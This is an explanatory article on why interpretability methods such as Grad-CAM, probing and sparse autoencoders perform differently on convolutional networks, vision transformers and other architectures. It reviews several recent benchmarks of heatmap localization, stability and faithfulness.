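# Why the same interpretability method works better on some neural network architectures than on others

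## What do these methods measure, and how do the architectures differ?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. A network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its developers choose how the operations are arranged, but training sets the numbers inside them, called weights. Nobody can tell what a network does with an image or a sentence by looking at its millions or billions of weights, so interpretability researchers build tools to find out, usually developing each tool on one kind of network first. In the 2010s that was often the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognizing images. Today it is mostly the transformer, the design behind chatbots and many newer image models. A tool developed on one may or may not work on the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez,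 Wu and colleagues (2026), lists as an open problem whether current tools and findings apply only to transformers or to neural networks in general.

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its operations, such as convolution, attention or recurrence, regardless of its training or weights. A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Different families often share nearly the same architecture, so if a tool works on Llama but fails on Qwen, the cause is probably a difference in training.

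### Attribution, dissection and probing

Attribution methods score each part of the input, or each internal component, by its contribution to an output. For example, when an image classifier labels a photograph "beagle", an attribution method gives every pixel a score. Displaying the scores as colours over the photograph makes a heatmap. If the dog is bright and the sofa behind it is dark, a viewer will conclude that the classifier relied on the dog. The heatmap shows where the evidence was but not how the network processed it.

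Five kinds of attribution method matter for the comparison of architectures:

- Gradient methods compute how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed very slightly.
- Grad-CAM takes the coarse spatial maps near the end of a network, weights each map by how strongly the label's score depends on it, and adds them up into one heatmap.
- Attention rollout multiplies together a transformer's tables of token-to-token weights, layer after layer, to estimate how much each patch of the image feeds into the prediction.
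- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at every step among the inputs to that step so that the total stays the same.
- Perturbation methods hide parts of the input, run the network again, and record how far the output moves.

Perturbation methods don't need access to the inside of the network, so they run on any architecture, but they take longer to run. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran thirteen attribution methods on eight image classifiers. Occlusion, which slides a blank square across the picture, took 11 seconds per image on average. SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the image, took about 0.02 seconds.

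Dissection describes what a single internal unit or feature responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a channel in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier, that responds to dogs' heads whichever way the dog is facing. They generated an image to excite the channel as much as possible and got an anatomically impossible but recognizable dog's head. The real photographs that excited it most also showed dogs' heads. They also traced how the network builds the channel. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and then joins them.

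That kind of inspection takes a person a long time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated a simpler version in *Network Dissection*. They collected images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, with 1,197 concepts in their illustration of the method. For each channel, they kept only the places where its activation was in its top half per cent, enlarged the map to the size of the image, and measured its overlap with the outlined area for each concept. The overlap score is the shared area divided by the combined area, and a channel that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept. This threshold is low, but they found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. The method requires each channel to have a spatial map that can be compared with the outlines. It also requires the concept to be in the labelled set, or the channel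 will look meaningless.

Probing tests whether some information can be read from a model's internal activations. The researcher records the activations for many labelled examples and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, fed sentences from film reviews to three Llama models and trained probes to tell praise from complaint. In the model with 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on the last token at layer 14 was right 95.3% of the time. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was right 72.1% of the time when asked directly for the sentiment, while the best probe on its activations was right 94.5% of the time.

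Probing results depend heavily on which tokens and layer the researcher probes. When Di Palma and colleagues used probes to classify text by six emotions, the best last-token probe on the 8-billion-parameter model reached 68.9%. A probe that combined the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens at the first layer reached 86.9%. A low score can therefore mean that the information is in other tokens or another layer.

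### What there is to read in each architecture

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a spatial map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers filter the maps from earlier ones, and the maps shrink along the way, so each position covers a larger part of the image. At the end, a network such as ResNet-50 averages each map into a single number and computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those averages. This last step from activations to output is called the readout. A researcher can trace a label's score back to places in the image fairly easily because the readout is simple and the maps keep their layout until just before it.

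The original vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token computes a weight for every token and takes in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. This step is called attention, and its weights form a table with one row for each receiving token. ViT-B/16, a common version, divides an image 224 pixels wide into 196 patches, so its tables have 197 rows and 197 columns. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. Researchers can inspect the attention tables and lay out the patch tokens as a grid, but the patch tokens that come out of the last layer have no influence on the prediction, so Nishankar and colleagues had to apply Grad-CAM at the input to that layer.

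Hierarchical transformers bring back some features of convolutional networks. Swin, the best known, computes attention only within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers so that information can pass between them. It merges neighbouring patches until it reaches a grid of seven by seven positions, which it averages much as ResNet does. It has no class token, and each of its attention tables covers one window. PVT-v2 lets tokens attend to a shrunken version of the image, MaxViT combines attention within local blocks with attention over a sparse grid spanning the whole image, and MobileViT mixes in convolutions. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less computation. It drops the softmax (the step that turns raw scores into weights adding up to one) and never forms an explicit table of weights. Only some of the networks called vision transformers therefore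 contain the full attention table that some interpretability tools need.

A decoder-only language model, such as Llama, predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it, where a token is now a word or a piece of one. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their result to it. After layer ℓ the stream therefore holds

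h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's initial vector and a_k and m_k are the additions made by attention and by the perceptron in layer k. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. Much of the work on language models leans on this sum, since it lets a researcher credit parts of the output to separate components. The sum leaves out normalization, which rescales the vector each time a component reads it and which analysts often treat as a fixed factor. Besides the stream there are attention tables to read, one for each attention head in each layer.

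State-space models such as Mamba keep a fixed-size state as they process text. At each token, the model updates the state and computes its output from it, and the input helps determine what the state retains and loses. RWKV, a related recurrent design, builds its update on linear attention. These models also add each layer's result to a running vector and predict the next token from a final vector, but they store no table of weights between tokens. Any information the model retains about the beginning of a long text must therefore be in the state. Barez and colleagues consider it unsettled how such a state stores information and how researchers should trace the effect of a change through successive updates.

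A mixture of experts replaces the single perceptron in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them and combines their results. Most designs keep attention and the residual stream. The number of experts per layer ranges from 8 to 256 or more. Researchers can study the router's choices, but these choices also complicate experiments. In activation patching, a common experiment, researchers replace an activation with one from another input and observe the output. Barez and colleagues point out that in a mixture of experts, the replacement may also change which experts the later layers select, making it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the rerouting.

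### Units, features and superposition

A unit is one neuron or channel of a network. Many units stand for more than one thing, unlike the dog's head channel, which seems to stand for only one. Olah and colleagues describe another channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The images generated to excite this channel contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, so it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

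The alternative is to look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of units that stands for one concept. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a single direction in the residual stream that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. This direction involves many units, and it could be found by using an algorithm to sort the activations from just thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives into two clusters. A single direction may not fully capture how a model represents sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative tellings of the same event and tests whether what remains beyond the shared direction varies with tone and audience.

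The leading explanation for why a network spreads one concept over many units is superposition, which means storing more features than there are units. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and these work well enough if the features seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues saw what looks like superposition between two layers of InceptionV1. One layer has a dedicated car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car information over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs because the two rarely appear in the same picture.

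Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that units can become polysemantic even when a network has enough units for every feature. Finding polysemantic units therefore does not establish that superposition caused them.

If features are hidden in combinations of units, a researcher needs some way to recover them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. In the standard version, training minimizes

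‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A person or a language model then looks at the texts or images that activate each feature and writes a description. Sparse autoencoders have yielded millions of features from large models, many easier to describe than single units. But in a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the dictionary may never activate, and retraining from a different random start can yield different features. Sparse autoencoders can also recover describable features where there is no superposition, so their success doesn't settle that question either.

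### Five senses of quality

Papers that call one method better than another, or one model more interpretable than another, may have quite different tests in mind.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. A typical test alters the pixels that a heatmap scores highly and checks whether the output changes more than when low-scoring pixels are altered.

Localization is how well a heatmap falls on the object named by the image label. In the Pointing Game, a common test, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. The test is lenient. In the images Nishankar and colleagues used, the box filled 59% of the picture on average, and a randomly chosen pixel scored 0.61. They added a stricter measure, the share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the object's exact outline, on which a random map scores 0.18.

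Stability is how little an explanation changes when something irrelevant changes, such as faint noise in the image or the random initialization of a sparse autoencoder. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful. Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 was the most stable method in the benchmark, but its maps were nearly flat and its Pointing Game score was 0.64, hardly better than choosing a pixel at random.

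Human comprehension is whether people understand an explanation and can use it, for instance to predict the model's behaviour more accurately than they could without it. A weaker test is whether a description seems right to people. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, along with a proposed label. Among the channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels written by people.

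A test of causal effect checks whether the output changes when a researcher removes or replaces the component that an explanation identifies. Probes need this test most, because they can detect information that the model's later layers never use. One way to test a probe is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along its direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, that is evidence that the model was using something along that direction. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

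The published lists of criteria differ. Barez and colleagues, who write mostly about language models, include causal and human tests but not localization. Nishankar and colleagues, who write about images, do the reverse.

### Three ways for a method to disappoint

Saying that a method does not work on an architecture can mean that nobody can run it there at all. Attention rollout requires an attention table that covers the whole image and a class token with a row in that table. ResNet-50 has neither, and of the seven transformers in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, only ViT-B/16 has both. AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation made for transformers, could not be properly applied to some networks because it needs a rule for each type of operation, and nobody had supplied rules for the newer kinds of attention. The software would still have produced heatmaps on those networks by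 falling back on generic rules, but Nishankar and colleagues left the entries blank because a bad score would have reflected the wrong algorithm. Not every study takes this care, so readers may mistake the effect of a missing rule for a poor result from the method itself.

A method may also run but give a poor answer. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 in the Pointing Game on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 for a randomly chosen pixel. Grad-CAM may be misrepresenting what the network uses, or the network may be relying on the background, in which case the heatmap is right and the test wrongly assumes that the network uses the object. The problem is most likely Grad-CAM, because on the same network SmoothGrad scored 0.92 and occlusion, which measures how the output changes when part of the picture is removed, scored 0.88.

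Alternatively, the method may give a good answer about a model that is itself harder to describe. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a blend of all of them. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network classifies every image as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. The dissection method correctly found that the new channels rarely correspond to anything a person would name. Because the rotation destroyed no information, a search over directions could in principle find the old detectors again. The rotated layer is harder to describe one channel at a time, which matters for transformers because the design of a residual stream doesn't favour its individual axes over any other set of directions.

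## Do heatmap methods that work on convolutional networks also work on vision transformers?

Most heatmap methods run on vision transformers, and some work well there, but a method's score on a convolutional network poorly predicts its score on a particular transformer. For example, Grad-CAM places its heatmaps about as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, but only a little better than a random map on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. The most direct evidence is a benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026. They ran the same methods on the same images with the same scoring software for every network.

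### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The networks were ResNet-50 and seven transformers. ViT-B/16 has the original design, and the other six were Swin-B, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2, PVT-v2-B2 and two sizes of EfficientViT, B1 and the larger B2. The images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes the exact outlines of objects. Each network labelled every photograph, and each method then explained that label, even if it was wrong. To put the heatmaps on one scale, the researchers dropped minus signs and stretched each map to run from 0 to 1. A pixel that counted against the label therefore looks the same as one that counted for it.

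Six of the methods start from gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. SmoothGrad takes the mean gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and GradientSHAP is a related method that uses random baselines. Two more methods are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which weights each position in the spatial maps separately. Occlusion, RISE and LIME hide parts of the image. RISE uses many random masks, while LIME hides patches and fits a simple linear model to the results. These eleven methods have scores on all eight networks, while the remaining two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, have scores only on ViT-B/16.

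For localization, Nishankar and colleagues used the Pointing Game and their stricter measure, the share of a heatmap's brightness inside the object's exact outline, whose full name is the energy-based Pointing Game. For stability they used Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap over a few slightly altered copies of the image (three in this benchmark). Lower is better. Their main measure of faithfulness was Faithfulness Correlation. The software picks a random set S of pixels, alters them, records how far the network's output f falls, and repeats this with other sets. The score is the correlation, over the repetitions, between the fall in output and the total brightness of the altered pixels:

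FC = corr( Σ_{p in S} H(p), f(x) − f(x_S) ),

where H(p) is the brightness of the heatmap at pixel p, x is the image and x_S is the image with the pixels in S altered. If the heatmap matches what drives the output, altering brighter pixels should cause larger falls, and the correlation should be well above zero.

### Where the heatmaps fall

The table gives localization scores for five of the methods on five of the networks. Each cell shows the Pointing Game score, then the energy-based score. Random guessing gives about 0.61 and 0.18.

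| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
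| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

Grad-CAM's energy-based score is nearly the same on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but it drops from 0.58 to 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2. The score is also low on the smaller EfficientViT-B1, at 0.39. Both EfficientViT models have a spatial map that Grad-CAM can use, the same size as Swin's, so a missing map doesn't explain the low scores.

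In the Pointing Game, the plain gradient scores close to random guessing on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. Integrated gradients scores 0.92 on ResNet-50 but only 0.62 to 0.66 on those four networks. Both methods do better on MobileViT-v2, which also uses convolutions. SmoothGrad is the steadiest of the group, scoring at least 0.70 on every network. It also has the best average rank in the Pointing Game, although Grad-CAM comes first or ties for first on five of the eight networks.

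The Pointing Game makes many of these heatmaps look better than they are. The boxes cover 59% of the picture on average but the objects only 18%, so most of the area inside the boxes is background, and any compact heatmap near the middle of the picture will score well. Grad-CAM has perfect Pointing Game scores of 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, but its energy-based scores on those networks are 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, so 40 to 49% of the brightness lies off the object. No method has an energy-based score above 0.60 on any network. On this stricter measure, VarGrad beats Grad-CAM on three networks and ties with it on two more, so Grad-CAM's lead in the Pointing Game is partly due to the boxes.

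The Pointing Game can also make a heatmap look worse than it is, because it checks only whether the brightest pixel is on the object. Grad-CAM++ scores 0.49 on ViT-B/16, below random guessing, which Nishankar and colleagues describe as a collapse. But 44% of the heatmap's brightness still falls on the object, compared with 51% on ResNet-50, so the map as a whole is not much worse.

The energy-based measure has its own bias against coarse heatmaps. On the hierarchical transformers, Grad-CAM computes a grid of seven by seven cells and enlarges it, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the heatmap cannot follow an outline closely. Gradient methods give every pixel its own score. Some of the brightness that Grad-CAM loses to the background is therefore due to its low resolution. The researchers also computed the energy-based score for only six methods, leaving out integrated gradients, GradientSHAP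 and every method that hides parts of the picture.

### Stability and faithfulness

The stability scores vary far more than the localization scores. Grad-CAM++ has a Max-Sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On Swin-B it is as stable as Grad-CAM, at about 0.2. VarGrad's Max-Sensitivity is 73.5 on Swin-B but 0.86 on PVT-v2.

A few extreme images produce much of this instability. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM++ on 100 images, the mean on ViT-B/16 was 18.1, but the median was 2.03 and the worst image scored 523. The median for Grad-CAM was 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ is less stable on this network by a factor of about eight, rather than the 67 the means suggest. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable heatmap for 78 of the 100 images. The scores also depend heavily on the software. Grad-CAM had a mean of 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main run and 0.27 in the repeat,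 which used a different implementation.

RISE was the most stable method on average across the networks, with scores between 0.19 and 0.44. Its heatmaps are very diffuse, like those of attention rollout, and a nearly flat map cannot change much.

Faithfulness Correlation gave no useful result. The averages for all methods and networks lie between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The settings probably explain this. The software altered only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a per cent of the picture, and did so only 20 times per image. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The scores for single images varied by about the same amount, 0.22 to 0.25, so they mostly reflect chance. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, which are the software's defaults except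 that they cut the repetitions from 100 to 20.

A second faithfulness measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes pixels in steps of 448. It came closer to finding a significant difference between the methods (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests), but its results are hard to interpret. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, even though nearly all its heatmaps on MaxViT-S peak inside the object's box. The benchmark provides good evidence about where heatmaps fall and how steady they are, but little about whether they match what drives the networks' outputs.

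### Do rankings carry over?

Someone choosing a method may care more about whether the best method on one network is also the best on another than about its exact score. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network and computed the rank correlation for every pair of networks. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The average was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48, so rankings carry over better than chance but weakly. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

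Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for most of that last result. Without them, the correlation between the published scores for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is about 0.87, and the nine remaining methods keep nearly the same order on the convolutional network and on the transformer with linear attention. Leaving the two out also raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from about 0.48 to 0.65, but lowers the correlation between ResNet-50 and Swin-B from 0.73 to 0.66.

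That fits an earlier, larger study that at first seems to contradict the benchmark. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (NeurIPS 2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 methods using 20 measures. For images, they tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and one transformer, DeiT, on everyday photographs, aerial scenes and retina scans. They concluded that rankings usually carry over well from one architecture to another, except for the Grad-CAM group and relevance propagation. DeiT has the same basic design as ViT-B/16, and the study included no transformers with windowed or linear attention, the designs on which Grad-CAM has most trouble. It also didn't measure localization.

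Klein and colleagues also showed how much a method's rank depends on the measure. On images, eleven measures of faithfulness placed Grad-CAM anywhere from 3rd to 12th out of 17. A method that combines attention with relevance propagation came first on three of the measures and last on another. In only 44% of cases, on average, were the measures' rankings of a method closer to each other than random rankings would be. The best all-round method in the study, GradientSHAP (which Klein and colleagues call Expected Gradients), was among the least stable in the 2026 benchmark. The two results are compatible because GradientSHAP ranked only seventh by Max-Sensitivity in the earlier study, and its good stability rating there came from ranking first on three other measures.

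The 2026 benchmark has limits that affect all its comparisons between architectures. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain part of any difference, and Nishankar and colleagues draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures. They downloaded pretrained networks, so training may differ too, and they ran everything with one random seed. ResNet-50 was the only convolutional network, so its results may not be typical of convolutional networks in general. No people judged the heatmaps. With only eight networks, the statistical test can distinguish two methods only if their average ranks, on a scale of eleven, differ by more than 5.34 places.

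### Medical images and a model trained on captions

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (CVPR workshop, 2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base (a vision transformer), and the image half of CLIP (a transformer that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions). They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images, and scored only images that the model had classified correctly. Their six measures cover how restoring or deleting the pixels brightest in the heatmap affects the output, how well heatmap scores match changes in output, and how stable the heatmap is under small changes to the image. None of the measures uses object outlines. They ranked the methods on each measure and averaged the ranks.

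The best method differed by model. SmoothGrad ranked first of eleven methods on ResNet-50 but last on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that averaging over noisy copies cleans up the gradients of a convolutional network but does harm in a transformer, where attention has already mixed information from the whole image.

The detailed results give this explanation little support. On ImageNet alone, SmoothGrad has the same average rank, 4.50, on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Its overall rank falls entirely because of the medical images, for which the supplement lists a different network, MedViT, that combines convolution with attention. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad was among the top four methods on every transformer in both the Pointing Game and stability. The overall ranking therefore reflects a change of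 both images and network, so the loss of quality can't be attributed to attention.

The comparison between ViT-Base and CLIP has a similar problem, because the models differ in patch size as well as training. According to the supplement, ViT-Base divided ImageNet pictures into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, while CLIP divided them into 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. The difference in rankings may therefore not be due to training alone, although the paper presents the models as the same architecture with different training. The average ranks are also rough. The main table and the supplement give different average ranks for ImageNet, and two of the six measures have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, so the average counts one measurement twice.

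The ImageNet scores do show one clear effect of architecture, which the paper does not discuss. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that alters the backward pass at every ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero. ViT-Base and CLIP use a different operation in place of ReLU, so the method has no effect on them. On both models, its scores for restoring and deleting pixels match those of the plain gradient to three decimal places. The software gave no error and produced plain gradient heatmaps labeled as guided backpropagation. The two methods still received different average ranks on ViT-Base, 8.67 and 8.33, but that gap must be due to chance.

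### Comparison with human gaze

Researchers can also compare heatmaps with where people look. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* for ResNet-50, ViT-Base and Vision Mamba, a state-space model that scans an image's patches in both directions. They trained the models, without gaze data, to recognize bird species, diagnose chest X-rays and identify emotions in faces. For the birds, 25 non-experts looked for what distinguished two similar species and then had three seconds to classify a photograph. One radiologist read the X-rays, and 20 people looked at the faces with no task.

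On birds, the correlation between heatmap and gaze was 0.74 for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, 0.60 for ViT-Base and 0.13 for Vision Mamba. On faces the order was the same, with 0.68, 0.46 and −0.11. On X-rays all three were low, at 0.15, 0.16 and −0.01.

These figures can't be used to rank the architectures, because they come from different heatmap methods. ResNet-50 had Grad-CAM and two related methods, while ViT-Base and Vision Mamba each had a version of relevance propagation adapted to their design. The method matters a good deal even within one network. On X-rays, replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights the same spatial maps without using gradients, raised the correlation for ResNet-50 from 0.15 to 0.35. The ResNet-50 heatmaps were also coarser, at 14 by 14 cells compared with 28 by 28 for ViT-Base. Gaze maps are smooth, which probably favours coarser and blurrier heatmaps.

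Training also affected how well the heatmaps matched human gaze. Stefani and colleagues trained a second version of ViT-Base with nearly all its weights frozen, updating little more than the final layer. The correlation with gaze on faces dropped from 0.46 to 0.28, even though the architecture and heatmap method were the same. They froze most of Vision Mamba in the same way, which may partly explain its low scores.

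On X-rays, Vision Mamba scored highest on another measure, the overlap between heatmap and gaze as two distributions. It scored 0.82, against 0.74 for ResNet-50 with Score-CAM and 0.48 for ViT-Base. Stefani and colleagues take its high overlap and zero correlation to mean that the heatmap is in the right region but has the wrong pattern of intensities. However, if the radiologist's gaze ranged over much of the image, a nearly uniform heatmap would also have high overlap and no correlation. A score for a completely uniform heatmap would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. The model was also right on only 64% of the X-rays, with three diagnoses to choose from, so there may have been little sound reasoning for a heatmap to show.

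Even a heatmap that matches human gaze perfectly might not be faithful to the model. A classifier may tell two birds apart by a patch of wing that people ignore, and an accurate heatmap would then differ from the gaze map. Stefani and colleagues say they do not treat resemblance to human gaze as a sign of a better explanation.

### An earlier result in favour of transformers

Evidence from 2023 seemed to show the opposite. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, tested seven heatmap methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They trained each network on five image collections and concluded that heatmaps are generally more coherent on transformers, where all seven methods had higher average scores.

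Their idea of quality was stability combined with responsiveness, and had nothing to do with where the object is. Consistency is how similar a heatmap stays when someone flips, rotates, blurs or recolours the picture and the network's prediction does not change. (For flips and rotations, the software turns the heatmap back before comparing.) Sensitivity is how different the heatmap becomes when the prediction does change, either because of the altered picture or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. The final score is their harmonic mean,

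COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity),

which is high only if both are high. A heatmap that always lit up the same patch of background for a given prediction, and a different patch for another, would do very well. The Pointing Game would give it a low score. This is the main reason the study can favour transformers while the 2026 benchmark finds that many methods localize worse on them.

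The advantage of transformers also came mostly from sensitivity. Convolutional networks were slightly ahead in consistency for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. High sensitivity is harder to interpret, because an erratic heatmap changes a lot whether or not the prediction does, so its high sensitivity partly offsets its low consistency. This may be why Grad-CAM++ had a COSE score 13 to 19 points higher, out of 100, on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 in every image collection, even though Nishankar and colleagues found it very stable on ResNet-50 and unstable on ViT-B/16.

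With Grad-CAM++, the convolutional network ConvNeXt scored higher than both transformers on all five image collections. Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers do better because every patch has access to the whole image, but this does not explain ConvNeXt's scores, since it has no attention. The convolutional average for Grad-CAM++ was low because of ResNet-50, the same network that represents all convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmark.

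## Why do heatmap methods break on some architectures?

All heatmap methods except those that hide parts of the image rely on something inside the network, such as a spatial map that feeds directly into the score or a complete table of attention weights. Each method's formula shows what it relies on, which is often enough to predict which designs will cause problems. But the published explanations for some failures are only guesses, and a few of them don't fit the evidence.

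### Grad-CAM and the readout

Grad-CAM works on the channels of one layer. Write A^k for the k-th channel, a grid with H rows and W columns, and y for the label's logit, which is its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. For each channel, the method averages the gradient of the logit over all positions:

α_k = (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} ∂y/∂A^k_{uv}.

The heatmap is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k), enlarged to the size of the image. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the label remains.

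Suppose the last layer of a very small network has two channels, each a grid of two by two. Read row by row, they hold (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The readout averages each channel, which gives 1 and 0.5, and multiplies the averages by weights of 1 and −1. The logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Raising any one position by 1 raises its channel's average by a quarter, so α is 0.25 for one channel and −0.25 for the other. The weighted map is

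0.25 × (4, 0, 0, 0) − 0.25 × (0, 0, 0, 2) = (1, 0, 0, −0.5).

The heatmap's entries add up to 0.5, which is the logit. After the ReLU, only the top left corner is bright, which is where the evidence for the label was.

If the same numbers are instead the final patch tokens of a vision transformer whose classifier reads only the class token, changing them has no effect on the logit. Every gradient is therefore zero, so both values of α are zero and the heatmap is empty. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, the documentation of an open-source image classification toolbox, warns users not to use the output of the last attention block in such networks. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that these final patch tokens are also untrained, because training relies on gradients too.

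The user must therefore choose an earlier layer. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places within a single transformer layer that could supply the "channels", including the normalized tokens, the attention table, the output of each attention head and the output of the perceptron. The user also has to decide how to treat the class token and whether to merge the attention heads. Each choice gives a different heatmap. Wall, Wang and colleagues found 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers, most of which did not fully describe how they had adapted the method. Users commonly choose the normalized tokens entering the last layer's attention, as Nishankar and colleagues did in their benchmark.

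Grad-CAM gets a gradient there, but its map no longer has to add up to the logit. In the small example, suppose the class token collects the four patches with attention weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and treat those weights as fixed. The logit is now 0.1 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.2. The gradients for the first channel are the attention weights, and their average is still 0.25. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map as before, with a bright top left corner, although the class token gave that corner little weight and the logit is negative. Averaging the gradients discards the attention pattern. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient keeps it and gives (0.4, 0, 0, −0.6), which adds up to −0.2.

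Convolutional networks have the same weakness if their readout treats positions differently. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) pasted four photographs into a grid, with the same class in two opposite corners, and rewired the network so that only one of those corners could affect the score. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, while methods that follow gradients back to the pixels correctly left the disconnected one dark. The weakness seems to have only a modest effect in practice on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM still scores 0.93 in the Pointing Game. Applying Grad-CAM at a much earlier layer might give worse results, since it localized poorly except near the final layer in the seven convolutional networks that Rao and colleagues tested.

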